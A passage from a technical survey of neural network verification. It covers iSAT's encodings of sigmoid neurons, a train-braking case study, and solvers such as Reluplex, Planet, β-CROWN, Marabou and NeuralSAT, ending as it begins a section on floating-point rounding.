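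The number of steps matches the largest depth in the 2015 table, but the results aren't comparable. The 2026 benchmark has different equations and a different property, and CORA's proof covers continuous motion rather than a simulator's approximation of it.

Tools can now verify sigmoid controllers with nonlinear physics on other benchmarks. One benchmark is a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and a controller with 192 hidden sigmoid neurons. CORA verified in 33 seconds that the drone reaches and holds its target height over 50 control steps. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could not verify the full set of starting states, but it succeeded for a set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions.

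The way a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, the organisers supplied two networks of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

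Small changes to the model of the loop can also reverse the verification result. In the standard version of a pendulum benchmark, the controller holds each action until the next control step, and three tools verified the property. The tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the same network violates the property.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, return to unrolling. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, builds one graph from all copies of the network and the physics, as bounded model checking does. This lets it track how a state depends on earlier ones. Tools that compute a separate box for each step lose this information. CLIPPER puts linear upper and lower bounds on every nonlinear part and uses a graphics processor to calculate the resulting limits, rather than passing the graph to a general solver. If these limits are too loose,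 it splits the problem at a neuron or at a state along the run and tries again.

The algorithm's closest predecessors, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, translate the unrolled system into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. On a benchmark that steers a simple car for 50 steps, OVERTVerify took 4.5 hours, OvertPoly 66 minutes, CLIPPER 79 seconds and CORA 13 seconds. CLIPPER certified six of the eight instances whose properties hold and computed the reachable states for the four whose properties fail. It could not verify the quadrotor or a spacecraft docking task, and no tool in the 2026 competition could verify the docking task either.

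These proofs apply to a discrete-time approximation of the continuous motion. Akinwande and colleagues use forward Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change is constant during each step. This is cruder than the Runge-Kutta method used in 2015, and it makes their running times hard to compare with the competition's results for continuous motion.

The networks in the competition remain small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved almost the same instances as in 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several benchmarks. They call for larger networks and for a standard file format like VNN-LIB that would describe the controller, the machine and the property together. Each team has to assemble these from separate files, with the property in plain text.

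## Three ways to give iSAT a sigmoid network

Unrolling a controller over many steps multiplies its neurons, so any saving on a single sigmoid neuron is repeated many times. In 2022, Grundt and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center and the University of Oldenburg, including iSAT's co-inventor Martin Fränzle, tested one possible saving: having iSAT treat the sigmoid as a single operation instead of assembling it from simpler ones. They expected iSAT to work best this way.

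### The encodings

The *compositional* encoding uses only operations that iSAT already supports. It is the multiplied-out form of the sigmoid from the earlier example neuron, y·(1 + exp(−x)) = 1, which the solver breaks into a negation, an exponential, an addition and a multiplication.

The *dedicated* encoding adds the sigmoid to iSAT as an operation with its own propagator, so each neuron's activation is one constraint with no intermediate variables.

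The *approximating* encoding covers the curve with boxes, as NeVer did in 2010. It cuts the range from −8 to 8 into 32 pieces of width 0.5 and adds one unbounded piece at each end, which makes 34 implications per neuron. One of them is roughly

```
(2 ≤ x < 2.5) implies (0.880 ≤ y < 0.925)
```

NeVer's boxes of this width were all 0.125 high. The boxes here follow the curve more closely, and the one between x = 4 and x = 4.5 is only 0.007 high. But they are all 0.5 wide and are not refined.

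### One routine for the whole curve

The dedicated propagator relies on the fact that the sigmoid is continuous and always rises. The smallest x in an interval therefore gives the smallest y and the largest x gives the largest y, so two evaluations are enough to find the exact range. The same holds in the other direction with the inverse function,

sig⁻¹(y) = −ln(1/y − 1)

Suppose x lies in [−1, 2] and y in [0.4, 1], and the solver keeps three decimals.

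1. Forwards: sig(−1) is about 0.2689 and sig(2) about 0.8808. Rounding outwards gives [0.268, 0.881]. The part of this range inside the old interval for y is [0.4, 0.881].
2. Backwards: sig⁻¹(0.4) is about −0.4055, which rounds down to −0.406. At the other end, sig⁻¹(0.881) is slightly above 2, so the old limit of 2 remains. The new interval for x is [−0.406, 2].

The real program rounds to the next floating-point number, so it loses far less than this example. It also needs a rule for the ends of the curve, because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so its inverse has no value there. The propagator treats a limit of 0 or less on y as minus infinity for x, and a limit of 1 or more as plus infinity.

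The algorithms appear to contain a slip here. The check that should exclude y = 0 and y = 1 tests for infinite values, and the backward routine checks for x = 0 instead. As printed, the backward routine would discard x = 0 when the lower limit on y is 0.5, although sig(0) = 0.5 is a valid solution. The slip may exist only in the paper, but one this small in a hand-written propagator could invalidate a proof.

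Composition already gives exact ranges for a single neuron, apart from rounding and the minimum progress rule, so the dedicated propagator can't tighten them further. Any advantage has to come from fewer propagator calls, fewer variables and fewer chances to discard a small improvement.

### When should the train brake?

Most of the experiments concern a simplified part of the European Train Control System. One train follows another on the same track, and a network decides whether the following train must make an emergency stop. In the worst case, the train ahead is standing still. The following train can slow down at no more than 0.7 m/s² and must stop at least 400 metres short of the train ahead. At 25 m/s it needs about 446 metres to stop, so it has to brake once the gap falls below 846 metres.

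Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks on 200,000 generated examples. Each network receives the train's speed and the positions of both trains, and has one output for braking and one against. The networks have two to five hidden layers with 12, 25, 50 or 100 neurons per layer, for a total of 24 to 500 hidden neurons.

For the comparison of encodings, iSAT searched for an input on which the vote against braking wins. It did so under four conditions:

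- with no restriction on the inputs;
- with the following train behind the other one;
- with the trains 20 kilometres apart and a speed above 25 m/s;
- with both trains on the first 800 metres of track and a speed above 25 m/s.

A correct network has such inputs in the first three scenarios, since a train with enough room does not need to brake. The answer should be unsat only in the last scenario. The comparison therefore mostly measures how quickly iSAT finds solutions or candidate solutions. Only 16 of the 64 runs per encoding could test how well it proves a correct network safe.

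Each run had a limit of four hours. Subtracting four hours for every timeout from the total gives the average time of the finished runs:

| Encoding | Finished runs (of 64) | Total time | Average finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.87 days | about 8 minutes |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.74 days | about 18 minutes |
| Approximating | 26 | 7.14 days | about 45 minutes |

The averages cover different sets of runs, so comparing them doesn't give the speedup on the same tasks. On individual runs, the dedicated encoding was never noticeably slower than composition, and it helped most on the long ones.

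The box approximation was often ten or more times slower than the dedicated encoding, though it was much faster on a few runs. It also produced no proof in the last scenario, where both other encodings proved the property for two networks, one with two layers of 25 neurons and the other with two layers of 50. The box approximation returned a candidate solution for one of these networks and timed out on the other.

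Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many implications make the Boolean part of the search too hard, but they did not test this. Boxes of width 0.5 may also be too coarse for the proof, which would explain the candidate solution. Refining the boxes might have worked, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fixed boxes than against abstraction in general.

### A fault in the handling of long sums

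During these runs, the team noticed that iSAT spent a lot of time preparing formulas before the search began. They isolated the problem with a formula that contains no network at all:

y = (1/n)·x0 + (1/n)·x1 + ... + (1/n)·xn

All variables lie between 0 and 1, and the solver only has to find values that satisfy the constraints. Setting them all to 0 is a solution, yet the measured preparation time rose exponentially with n.

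The cause was the shape of the *syntax tree*, the structure in which a program stores a formula. iSAT tended to build a lopsided tree for a sum, adding one term at a time. For 1,024 terms, such a tree can be 1,023 additions deep, and the preparation routines had to descend through all of them. The patched version builds a balanced tree, as Giacobbe and colleagues did for their digit classifier, and needs only ten levels for the same sum.

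The repair also shortened the search itself. The team did not determine why, but interval propagation may explain it. If the solver narrows the first term in a chain, the change may have to pass through every later partial sum before it reaches the total, whereas in a balanced tree it passes through ten.

Solving time still grew exponentially after the repair, but much more slowly, and both versions ran out of the 16 gigabytes of memory above n = 4,096. Weighted sums can therefore make iSAT slow or exhaust its memory even without sigmoids.

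JET, a newer interval solver, also breaks long sums into small constraints and has run into the same problem. Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested it on ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. It solved two of nine instances within five minutes and timed out on the rest. Its developers say the rapid growth in the number of small constraints is one of two main bottlenecks, and they plan to look for other ways to break up the sums.

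### The harder braking property

Grundt and colleagues next used the repaired solver to check a property that matters for safety. Whenever the trains are within 400 metres of each other, anywhere on the 50-kilometre track, and the speed is between 20 and 80 m/s, the network must vote to brake. The team had dropped the approximating encoding because it performed so badly.

The training data contained no examples from inside the safety distance. The formula that supplied the correct answers also fails there, because the remaining braking distance is negative and the formula would advise against braking. The property therefore checks how the networks generalize to a more dangerous situation, which can't be tested with held-out examples from the same data.

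The dedicated encoding finished 8 of the 16 runs and proved six networks safe. Composition finished four and proved two:

| Hidden layers | 12 per layer | 25 per layer | 50 per layer | 100 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | both | no proof | dedicated only | dedicated only |
| 3 | dedicated only | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| 4 | no proof | no proof | dedicated only | no proof |
| 5 | both | no proof | no proof | no proof |

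Size alone doesn't determine whether iSAT finds a proof. iSAT proved two networks with 200 hidden neurons safe but found no proof for the one with 50. Some of the ten unproved networks may violate the property, in which case no encoding could have proved them safe.

The proofs cover braking networks with 200 sigmoid neurons, compared with 32 for MathSAT on the electric-motor networks. But the tasks differ too much to rank the solvers. The braking networks have three inputs instead of nine, which greatly reduces the space an interval solver has to split.

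### Handwritten digits

The other test used two classifiers for MNIST handwritten digits, one with 588 hidden neurons and one with 1,176. The team sampled 20 images and asked whether changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the classification.

For each image, iSAT received nine separate constraint systems, one for each wrong digit, and had to determine whether that digit could score at least as high as the right one. This made 180 systems per network and 360 in total, again with a limit of four hours each.

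The dedicated encoding proved 119 of the 360 systems unsat, and composition proved 118. All other runs timed out, so iSAT found no counterexamples or candidate solutions. The running times were also essentially equal, apart from outliers.

The 119 proofs concern only two networks, although the paper describes the proofs as networks proved safe. Each proof rules out one wrong digit for one image. Proving a network robust for an image takes nine proofs, one for each wrong digit, so the 119 proofs establish robustness for at most 13 of the 40 pairs of image and network. They might not establish it for any pair, since the paper does not report how the proofs were spread over the images.

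The smaller and the larger network accounted for almost equal numbers of proofs, so doubling the number of neurons made little difference to how many proofs finished within the four-hour limit.

### Is one propagator per neuron best?

The braking results support the team's expectation. With the dedicated encoding, the solver proved the property for every network it had proved with composition, and for four more. But the braking tests covered only 16 related networks and one property, and the gain disappeared on the digit classifiers. In the abstract, Grundt and colleagues describe the dedicated propagator as equal or better throughout. They are more cautious in the conclusion, where they question whether it justifies the programming effort and recommend writing one only for activation functions that occur often enough.

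A rough count helps to explain the digit result. Composition needs about three more operations per neuron than the dedicated propagator, whereas a weighted sum needs about one addition per weight:

| Network | Additions in the sums | Extra operations for composition |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, 2 layers of 12 | 204 | 72 |
| Braking, 2 layers of 100 | 10,500 | 600 |
| Digits, 588 hidden neurons | 386,120 | 1,764 |

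In the digit network, the saving is less than half a percent of the additions. The solver has so many sums to process that a faster sigmoid can hardly matter. The count doesn't fully explain the results, though, because only the dedicated encoding proved the braking network with two layers of 100 neurons, even though it saves just 6 percent or so there.

Where the solver splits may explain part of the remaining difference. Composition gives it more intermediate variables whose intervals it can split, and the team could not tell whether this sometimes helps. They tried several splitting rules, and none was clearly best. Tsao and Talbot avoid this choice in JET by splitting only the inputs, since these determine every later value in the network.

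Even a perfect sigmoid propagator also does not track the relations between neurons. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) distinguishes two sources of error in methods that carry linear formulas through a network: the dependency problem and the approximation of each activation function. Such methods handle the weighted sums exactly but lose precision at the activation functions. iSAT with the dedicated propagator instead computes the exact range of each sigmoid but does not track how the terms of a sum depend on each other.

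The braking property shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the solver has narrowed the rear train's position to between 10,000 and 10,600 metres. The train ahead is at most 400 metres further on, so its position lies between 10,000 and 11,000. A neuron that subtracts the rear position from the front one then receives an interval from −600 to 1,000, although the true distance is between 0 and 400. The solver has to split the track into much shorter stretches before the neuron's input reflects the condition in the property. Tsao and Talbot name relations of this kind as the other bottleneck for JET, and they plan to replace plain intervals with a representation that can express such relations.

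Work on linear approximations also casts doubt on judging neurons one at a time. Min Zhang of East China Normal University and co-authors compared several definitions of the tightest approximation for a single sigmoid-like neuron and found that each was better only on some networks. They proposed measuring tightness over the whole network instead. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues had already given iSAT3 a special function that calculated a controller's entire output in one routine rather than neuron by neuron.

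### Beyond the plain sigmoid

*Functional verification of cyber-physical systems containing machine-learnt components* (Moradkhani and Fränzle, 2021) also uses iSAT for networks whose activation functions have no linear pieces. Composition is useful here because it needs no change to the solver. Grundt and colleagues likewise consider iSAT's main strength to be how quickly it can support a new nonlinear function, rather than how it handles the linear sums.

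For some of these functions, a dedicated propagator would give tighter ranges as well as save time. Swish, defined as x·sig(x), contains x twice. If x lies in [−1, 1], composition puts sig(x) between 0.269 and 0.731 and the product between −0.731 and 0.731. The true range is [−0.269, 0.731], about a third narrower. A propagator for the whole function could find this range directly, but it would need a more complex rule than the sigmoid's because Swish first falls and then rises. The plain sigmoid was therefore a hard test for dedicated propagators, since composition already gives it exact ranges.

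The Oldenburg group moved on to networks with memory in *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle, 2023), which uses iSAT to check how long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) behave over time. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and carries values from each step to the next. Sigmoid neurons act as gates that control how much of a value to keep, so the formula contains products of two unknowns as well as exponentials. iSAT accepts both, but each step of the sequence adds another copy of the network to the formula, as in bounded model checking.

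Network size is still a limit despite the wider coverage. In *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions* (2024), a doctoral thesis on using iSAT for such networks, Moradkhani still describes scalable automatic verification as missing. The 2022 experiments used only iSAT, so they do not show how it compares with verifiers written for neural networks. Grundt and colleagues called it indispensable to compare iSAT with other tools on both running time and precision.

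## Solvers built for neural networks

Verifiers written for neural networks keep each weighted sum whole, whereas iSAT breaks it into single additions. They treat the activation functions as the hard part. Most started with ReLU, which is linear in each of its two cases.

### Why general solvers stall

A neuron is *undecided* if its bounds allow its sum to be either positive or negative, and n undecided neurons have up to 2^n combinations of cases. A general SMT solver has to pick a neuron's case before the simplex algorithm can use that neuron. Until the solver has picked most of the cases, the linear constraints are often too weak to produce a conflict.

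Katz and colleagues proved that ReLU verification is NP-complete by translating SAT into ReLU networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause (p or q or r) becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

which is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − p. The network adds up the values of all m clauses, so its output can reach m only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem, and nobody has found an algorithm that is.

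Verifiers accept whole ranges of inputs, so the translation also has to force each input to be 0 or 1. The paper's expression for this doesn't work, because it also allows an input of 0.5. The theorem still holds, because max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5) works instead. For x between 0 and 1, it equals 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1.

The networks in this proof encode SAT formulas. In a trained network, deciding one neuron's state may also decide many others, so NP-completeness doesn't rule out a fast answer for such a network.

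### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, the Stanford team's 2017 solver, builds ReLU directly into the simplex algorithm. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron one variable for its sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x between 0 and 1, hidden values max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y equal to their sum. The task is to find an input for which y is at least 0.5.

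1. All values start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the hidden values, Reluplex raises the hidden value max(0, x) to 0.5 as well.
3. This neuron now has an output of 0.5 but a sum of 0, which violates ReLU. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. The sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The other neuron's sum becomes −0.5, and its output is already 0, as ReLU requires.

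All constraints now hold, so the answer is sat, and Reluplex never had to choose a case for either neuron.

Repairs can also undo each other endlessly, so Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases after repairing it five times. It tightens bounds throughout the search, and after it had split about 10 percent of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. When two bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can undo several splits at once if only an earlier one caused the conflict.

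The team tested Reluplex on the 45 collision-avoidance networks, prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. To compare Reluplex with general solvers, the team used two of these networks and eight simple queries, each requiring one output to reach a given value. All eight queries have a solution, and the time limit was four hours. Gurobi is a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer optimisation.

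| Solver | Solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 s |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s |
| Yices | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 min and 163 min |
| CVC4 and Z3 | 0 | |

Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid splitting cases and timed out whenever it could not. Since every answer was sat, the test doesn't measure how well the solvers prove properties. For Reluplex, the larger study on ACAS Xu does:

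| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: the score for "do nothing" stays below a limit | 41 networks proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "do nothing" is never the worst-rated action | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "do nothing" (first version) | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "do nothing" (second version) | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
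| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on the one network tested | |

Proofs took about 2.7 hours on average for the property in the top row and five minutes for the second version of "intruder straight ahead". Five further properties, each concerning one network, took between 5 and 50 hours. The team later judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the property was poorly chosen and the networks were not at fault.

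The deepest nesting of splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, whereas full enumeration would have reached 300. This supports the view that the worst case is a poor guide to how much splitting trained networks need, although the top-row property still needed 1.5 million splits.

Reluplex has the usual two parts of an SMT solver, a theory solver and a search that manages the cases. It gains speed by accepting only linear constraints and ReLU, so unlike iSAT3, it could not handle the sines in the cart-pole's equations of motion or its sigmoid controller.

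### Planet: a triangle around each neuron

Reluplex was not the only new solver in 2017. Rüdiger Ehlers of the University of Bremen built Planet, described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, which gives the solver linear information about a neuron before anyone has chosen its case. If a neuron's sum a lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, the output h satisfies

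```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ a
h ≤ u · (a − l) / (u − l)
```

These three inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU curve. For a sum in [−1, 2], the last one becomes h ≤ 2·(a + 1)/3:

| Sum a | True output | Allowed by the triangle | Allowed by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.33 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

The triangle is an abstraction of the neuron, exact at both ends and loosest at a = 0. Tighter bounds shrink the triangle. If the solver derives an upper bound of 0.5 for a, the largest error falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Planet therefore starts by minimising and maximising every neuron's value with a linear program that includes the triangles and the negated property. It then uses the results to tighten the triangles, and repeats this until the gains become small.

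A modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat then chooses cases. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the cases chosen so far are still possible. If they are not, Planet looks for a small group of them that is enough to cause the conflict, and learns a clause that forbids only this group. To find the group, it allows the chosen constraints to be violated and minimises the total violation. It then makes the most violated constraint strict again, and repeats this until the strict constraints contradict each other.

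Ehlers tested Planet on 500 robustness queries for a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the plain formulas. When Ehlers added the triangle constraints from Planet's linear relaxation, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases, and Yices improved but stayed slower. Much of the gain therefore came from the relaxation rather than Planet's own search. The lack of these constraints may also partly explain why Gurobi did badly in the Reluplex comparison. Neither study included iSAT3, so they show an advantage only over general solvers for linear arithmetic.

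On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changes of up to 8 percent to the inner pixels couldn't cause one image of a 3 to be classified as a 4. With changes of up to 12 percent, it timed out after four hours. Ehlers had simplified the classifier for the test because solving a single linear program for the original took more than 30 minutes.

Planet keeps more of a SAT solver than Reluplex does, including clause learning. It handles any neuron whose function is made of linear pieces, such as max-pooling neurons, which return the largest of several values. It cannot handle smooth functions unless they are replaced with linear pieces.

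### Straight-line bounds on a graphics processor

*Bound propagation* avoids the linear programs. It keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line, h ≥ α·a, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. It then substitutes these lines backwards from the output until only the network's inputs remain. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind, and the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it.

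The small network from the first section shows why this loses less than intervals do. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, its hidden neurons have the sums a1 = x1 − x2 and a2 = x1 + x2 − 1, and its output is y = h1 + h2. Both sums lie in [−1, 1], so the upper lines are

```
h1 ≤ (a1 + 1)/2 = (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (a2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2)/2
```

Adding them gives y ≤ x1 + 0.5, so y is at most 1.5, compared with 2 for intervals. The bound is tighter because x2 cancels, as it does in the real network when both neurons are active.

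The bound still doesn't prove the true property y ≤ 1. *Branch and bound* closes the gap by splitting an undecided neuron and computing new bounds for each case:

- If neuron 1 is inactive, h1 = 0 and y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2, which is at most 1. This case is finished, although neuron 2 is still undecided.
- If neuron 1 is active, y ≤ x1 − x2 + (x1 + x2)/2, which can reach 1.5, so neuron 2 needs a split too. If it is active, y = 2·x1 − 1. If it is inactive, y = x1 − x2. Neither can exceed 1.

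The proof takes three finished cases instead of the lazy solver's four, and intervals alone could not settle the property at all.

The α in the verifier's name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. In the same network, a slope of 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2·x1 − 1, and so a lower limit of −1, while a slope of 0 gives the exact limit of 0. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the program can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point without risking a false proof.

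The β refers to information from the splits, which plain CROWN can't fully use. Suppose that when neuron 1 is inactive, a later neuron has the upper bound x1 − x2 + 0.5. Over the whole input square, this reaches 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but neuron 1 would be active at that point. When neuron 1 is inactive, x2 − x1 is never negative, so adding β·(x2 − x1) to the bound is safe for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1, the x terms cancel and the bound drops from 1.5 to 0.5.

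Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, proved that with the best α and β this calculation gives the same bound as a linear program with triangle relaxations, if the bounds of the inner neurons stay fixed. In practice it can give a tighter bound, because it can also improve those inner bounds. They proved too that the method is complete for ReLU networks, since splitting every undecided neuron leaves an exact linear problem.

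They tested it on three image classifiers with 100 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour per property. These are the results for one classifier. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron to split.

| Method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN on a GPU, without β | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
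| β-CROWN on a GPU, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN on a GPU, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many cases as linear programming did, in a tenth of the time. A case took about 2.3 seconds with linear programming and less than half a millisecond with β-CROWN, because a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. Processing each case quickly mattered more here than searching cleverly. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware, and Wang and colleagues took the competing tools' times from earlier publications.

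Bounds combined with splitting can prove much more than bounds alone. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, CROWN proved 15.8 percent of 1,000 test images robust, and β-CROWN proved 72.7 percent. Attacks had shown that at most 73.2 percent could be robust.

### Lines around a sigmoid

The 2021 method covers only ReLU. The current verifier, α,β-CROWN, also accepts sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, as well as recurrent networks and transformers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An extension called GenBaB lets it branch on functions that have no linear pieces.

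A sigmoid also fits between two straight lines. For sums from 0 to 2 the curve bends downwards, so it lies above the line that joins its endpoints and below any tangent:

```
0.5 + 0.190·a  ≤  sig(a)  ≤  0.534 + 0.197·a + rounding
```

The upper line is the tangent at a = 1, and the two lines are never more than 0.047 apart. An interval for the same neuron would be 0.38 wide. If the verifier splits the range at a = 1 and draws new lines for each half, the largest gap falls to 0.012. If a range includes both negative and positive sums, the curve changes from convex to concave within it, so the verifier has to choose the lines more carefully.

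Each split tightens the lines, but no finite number of splits makes them exact. The completeness proof for ReLU therefore doesn't apply, and a property that holds with no margin may stay undecided forever, as in iSAT.

α,β-CROWN retains the case splits of SMT solving but was not designed around a SAT solver. It also expects a different kind of problem. It needs a calculation that runs from a bounded set of inputs to an output, and it bounds the result. iSAT accepts any mixture of equations and "or" constraints, whether or not they describe such a calculation. That freedom matters for a formula that combines a network with other conditions, and much less for a plain robustness query.

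In 2025 its developers further improved how it uses failed cases by adding Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of the input region that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the inner bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' report that this can more than halve both problem size and running time in stability proofs with Lyapunov functions.

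### Marabou, the successor of Reluplex

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, and most of its core has since been replaced. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that computes CROWN-style bounds at each new search state and passes them to the simplex algorithm.

The repair rules are no longer the default either. Their replacement, DeepSoI, starts from a solution of the relaxed problem and measures how far the neurons' outputs are from what ReLU requires. It then tries to reduce the total error, making some choices at random. If the total reaches zero, the result is a solution to the original problem. If the search gets stuck, Marabou splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

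Part of the progress comes from engineering. Marabou now represents a split as a change to a variable's bounds, so it no longer has to add equations and rebuild the simplex algorithm's table. In the developers' measurements, this more than halved the time spent in the simplex algorithm.

Of the network solvers, Marabou remains the closest to a general constraint solver. It supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, and users can add their own linear constraints between any variables. This lets them unroll a controller. One team encoded k copies of a robot's navigation network and the robot's movements between them, then required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in which the robot would circle forever, and some of them also occurred on the real robot.

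Marabou handles sigmoid and tanh as MathSAT handles exponentials, by adding straight-line bounds where a candidate solution does not lie on the curve. As of version 2.0, this refinement covers only those two functions. iSAT can express many other functions, such as Swish, using operations it already supports.

### Learning from failed cases

Basic branch and bound discards the reason a case failed, so it may run into the same conflict elsewhere in the search. To avoid this, NeuralSAT combines bound propagation with clause learning. It has one true/false variable per ReLU neuron, a SAT-style search over these variables, and a theory solver that uses linear programming and CROWN-style bounds.

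Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, trace it on a network with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2:

```
h1 = max(0, −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = −h1 + h2 − 1
```

To prove y ≤ 0, NeuralSAT searches for an input with y > 0. The initial bounds allow y up to 1, so it guesses that neuron 2 is inactive. Then y is at most −1, which contradicts y > 0, so NeuralSAT learns that neuron 2 must be active. This means x1 + x2 > 1. Combined with the bounds, this gives neuron 1 a sum of at least 0.5, so it must be active too. Both neurons are now settled and the remaining linear constraints have no solution, so NeuralSAT returns unsat after a single guess.

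On a benchmark the developers call challenging, clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT solve 53 percent more problems. A restart clears all current decisions but keeps the learned clauses. The figure covers both techniques, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning. Still, it is some evidence against the concern that conflicts in densely connected networks involve too many neurons for learning to help. Planet's earlier results were mixed, since its learned clauses were usually short but were long on the digit query that timed out. Duong and colleagues write that both Planet and Reluplex sacrificed clause learning, but this is wrong about Planet, whose clause learning Ehlers describes in detail.

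NeuralSAT is closer to a standard SMT solver than α,β-CROWN is. Its true/false variables represent whether each neuron is active, so the method as published in 2023 depends on ReLU. By 2025 it ran on graphics processors and, according to its developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues' report, needed no tuning for individual benchmarks.

The other tools have since adopted the same idea. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) places Marabou underneath CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. When Marabou refutes a case, PICID traces the refutation back to the decisions it depends on. If the search has fixed eight neurons but the refutation relies on only two, the learned clause includes only those two and rules out far more combinations. PICID handles only ReLU so far.

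α,β-CROWN writes its lessons as linear inequalities called BICCOS cuts. Let r be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the search fails whenever neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive, the cut is r1 − r2 ≤ 0. For whole numbers this means the same as a clause. But bound propagation lets r take any value between 0 and 1 while a neuron is undecided, so the cut can tighten bounds before the search has decided either neuron.

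Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, test each undecided neuron in advance, whereas all of the methods above wait for a case to fail. They assume the neuron is active, compute quick bounds and record which other neurons this settles, then do the same assuming it is inactive. In NeuralSAT's example, this test would show before any guess that neuron 2 must be active, which forces neuron 1 to be active too. The resulting implications help the verifier abandon hopeless cases early and remove unnecessary neurons from learned cuts. Davis and Wu added the technique to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN and report 34 percent more unsat results in the best case.

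*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses learned clauses in a later query if that query concerns the same network and allows no inputs or outputs that the earlier one excluded. This suits a search for the largest safe neighbourhood of an image. If the solver finds a counterexample within a distance of 0.1 and next tries 0.05, every combination of neuron states it ruled out for 0.1 is also impossible for 0.05.

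These clauses and cuts all depend on neurons being either active or inactive, so the gains measured on ReLU networks are weak evidence of similar gains on sigmoid networks. iSAT's learned clauses work for both, but they come from conflicts that it finds using much weaker bounds.

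## The network on paper and the network as it runs

Most of the proofs so far concern a network that computes with real numbers, but the network in a car or an aircraft is a program that rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. Most verifiers written for neural networks also round, for speed.

This raises three questions about an unsat answer. Could rounding inside the solver have produced it by mistake? Does it hold for the program as well as for the real-valued network? And can someone who doesn't trust the solver check it?

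### How rounding leads to a false proof

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The rounding error in one operation is tiny, but a network may perform millions of operations, and the total error depends on the order in which the program adds numbers. Different libraries and chips use different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different scores.

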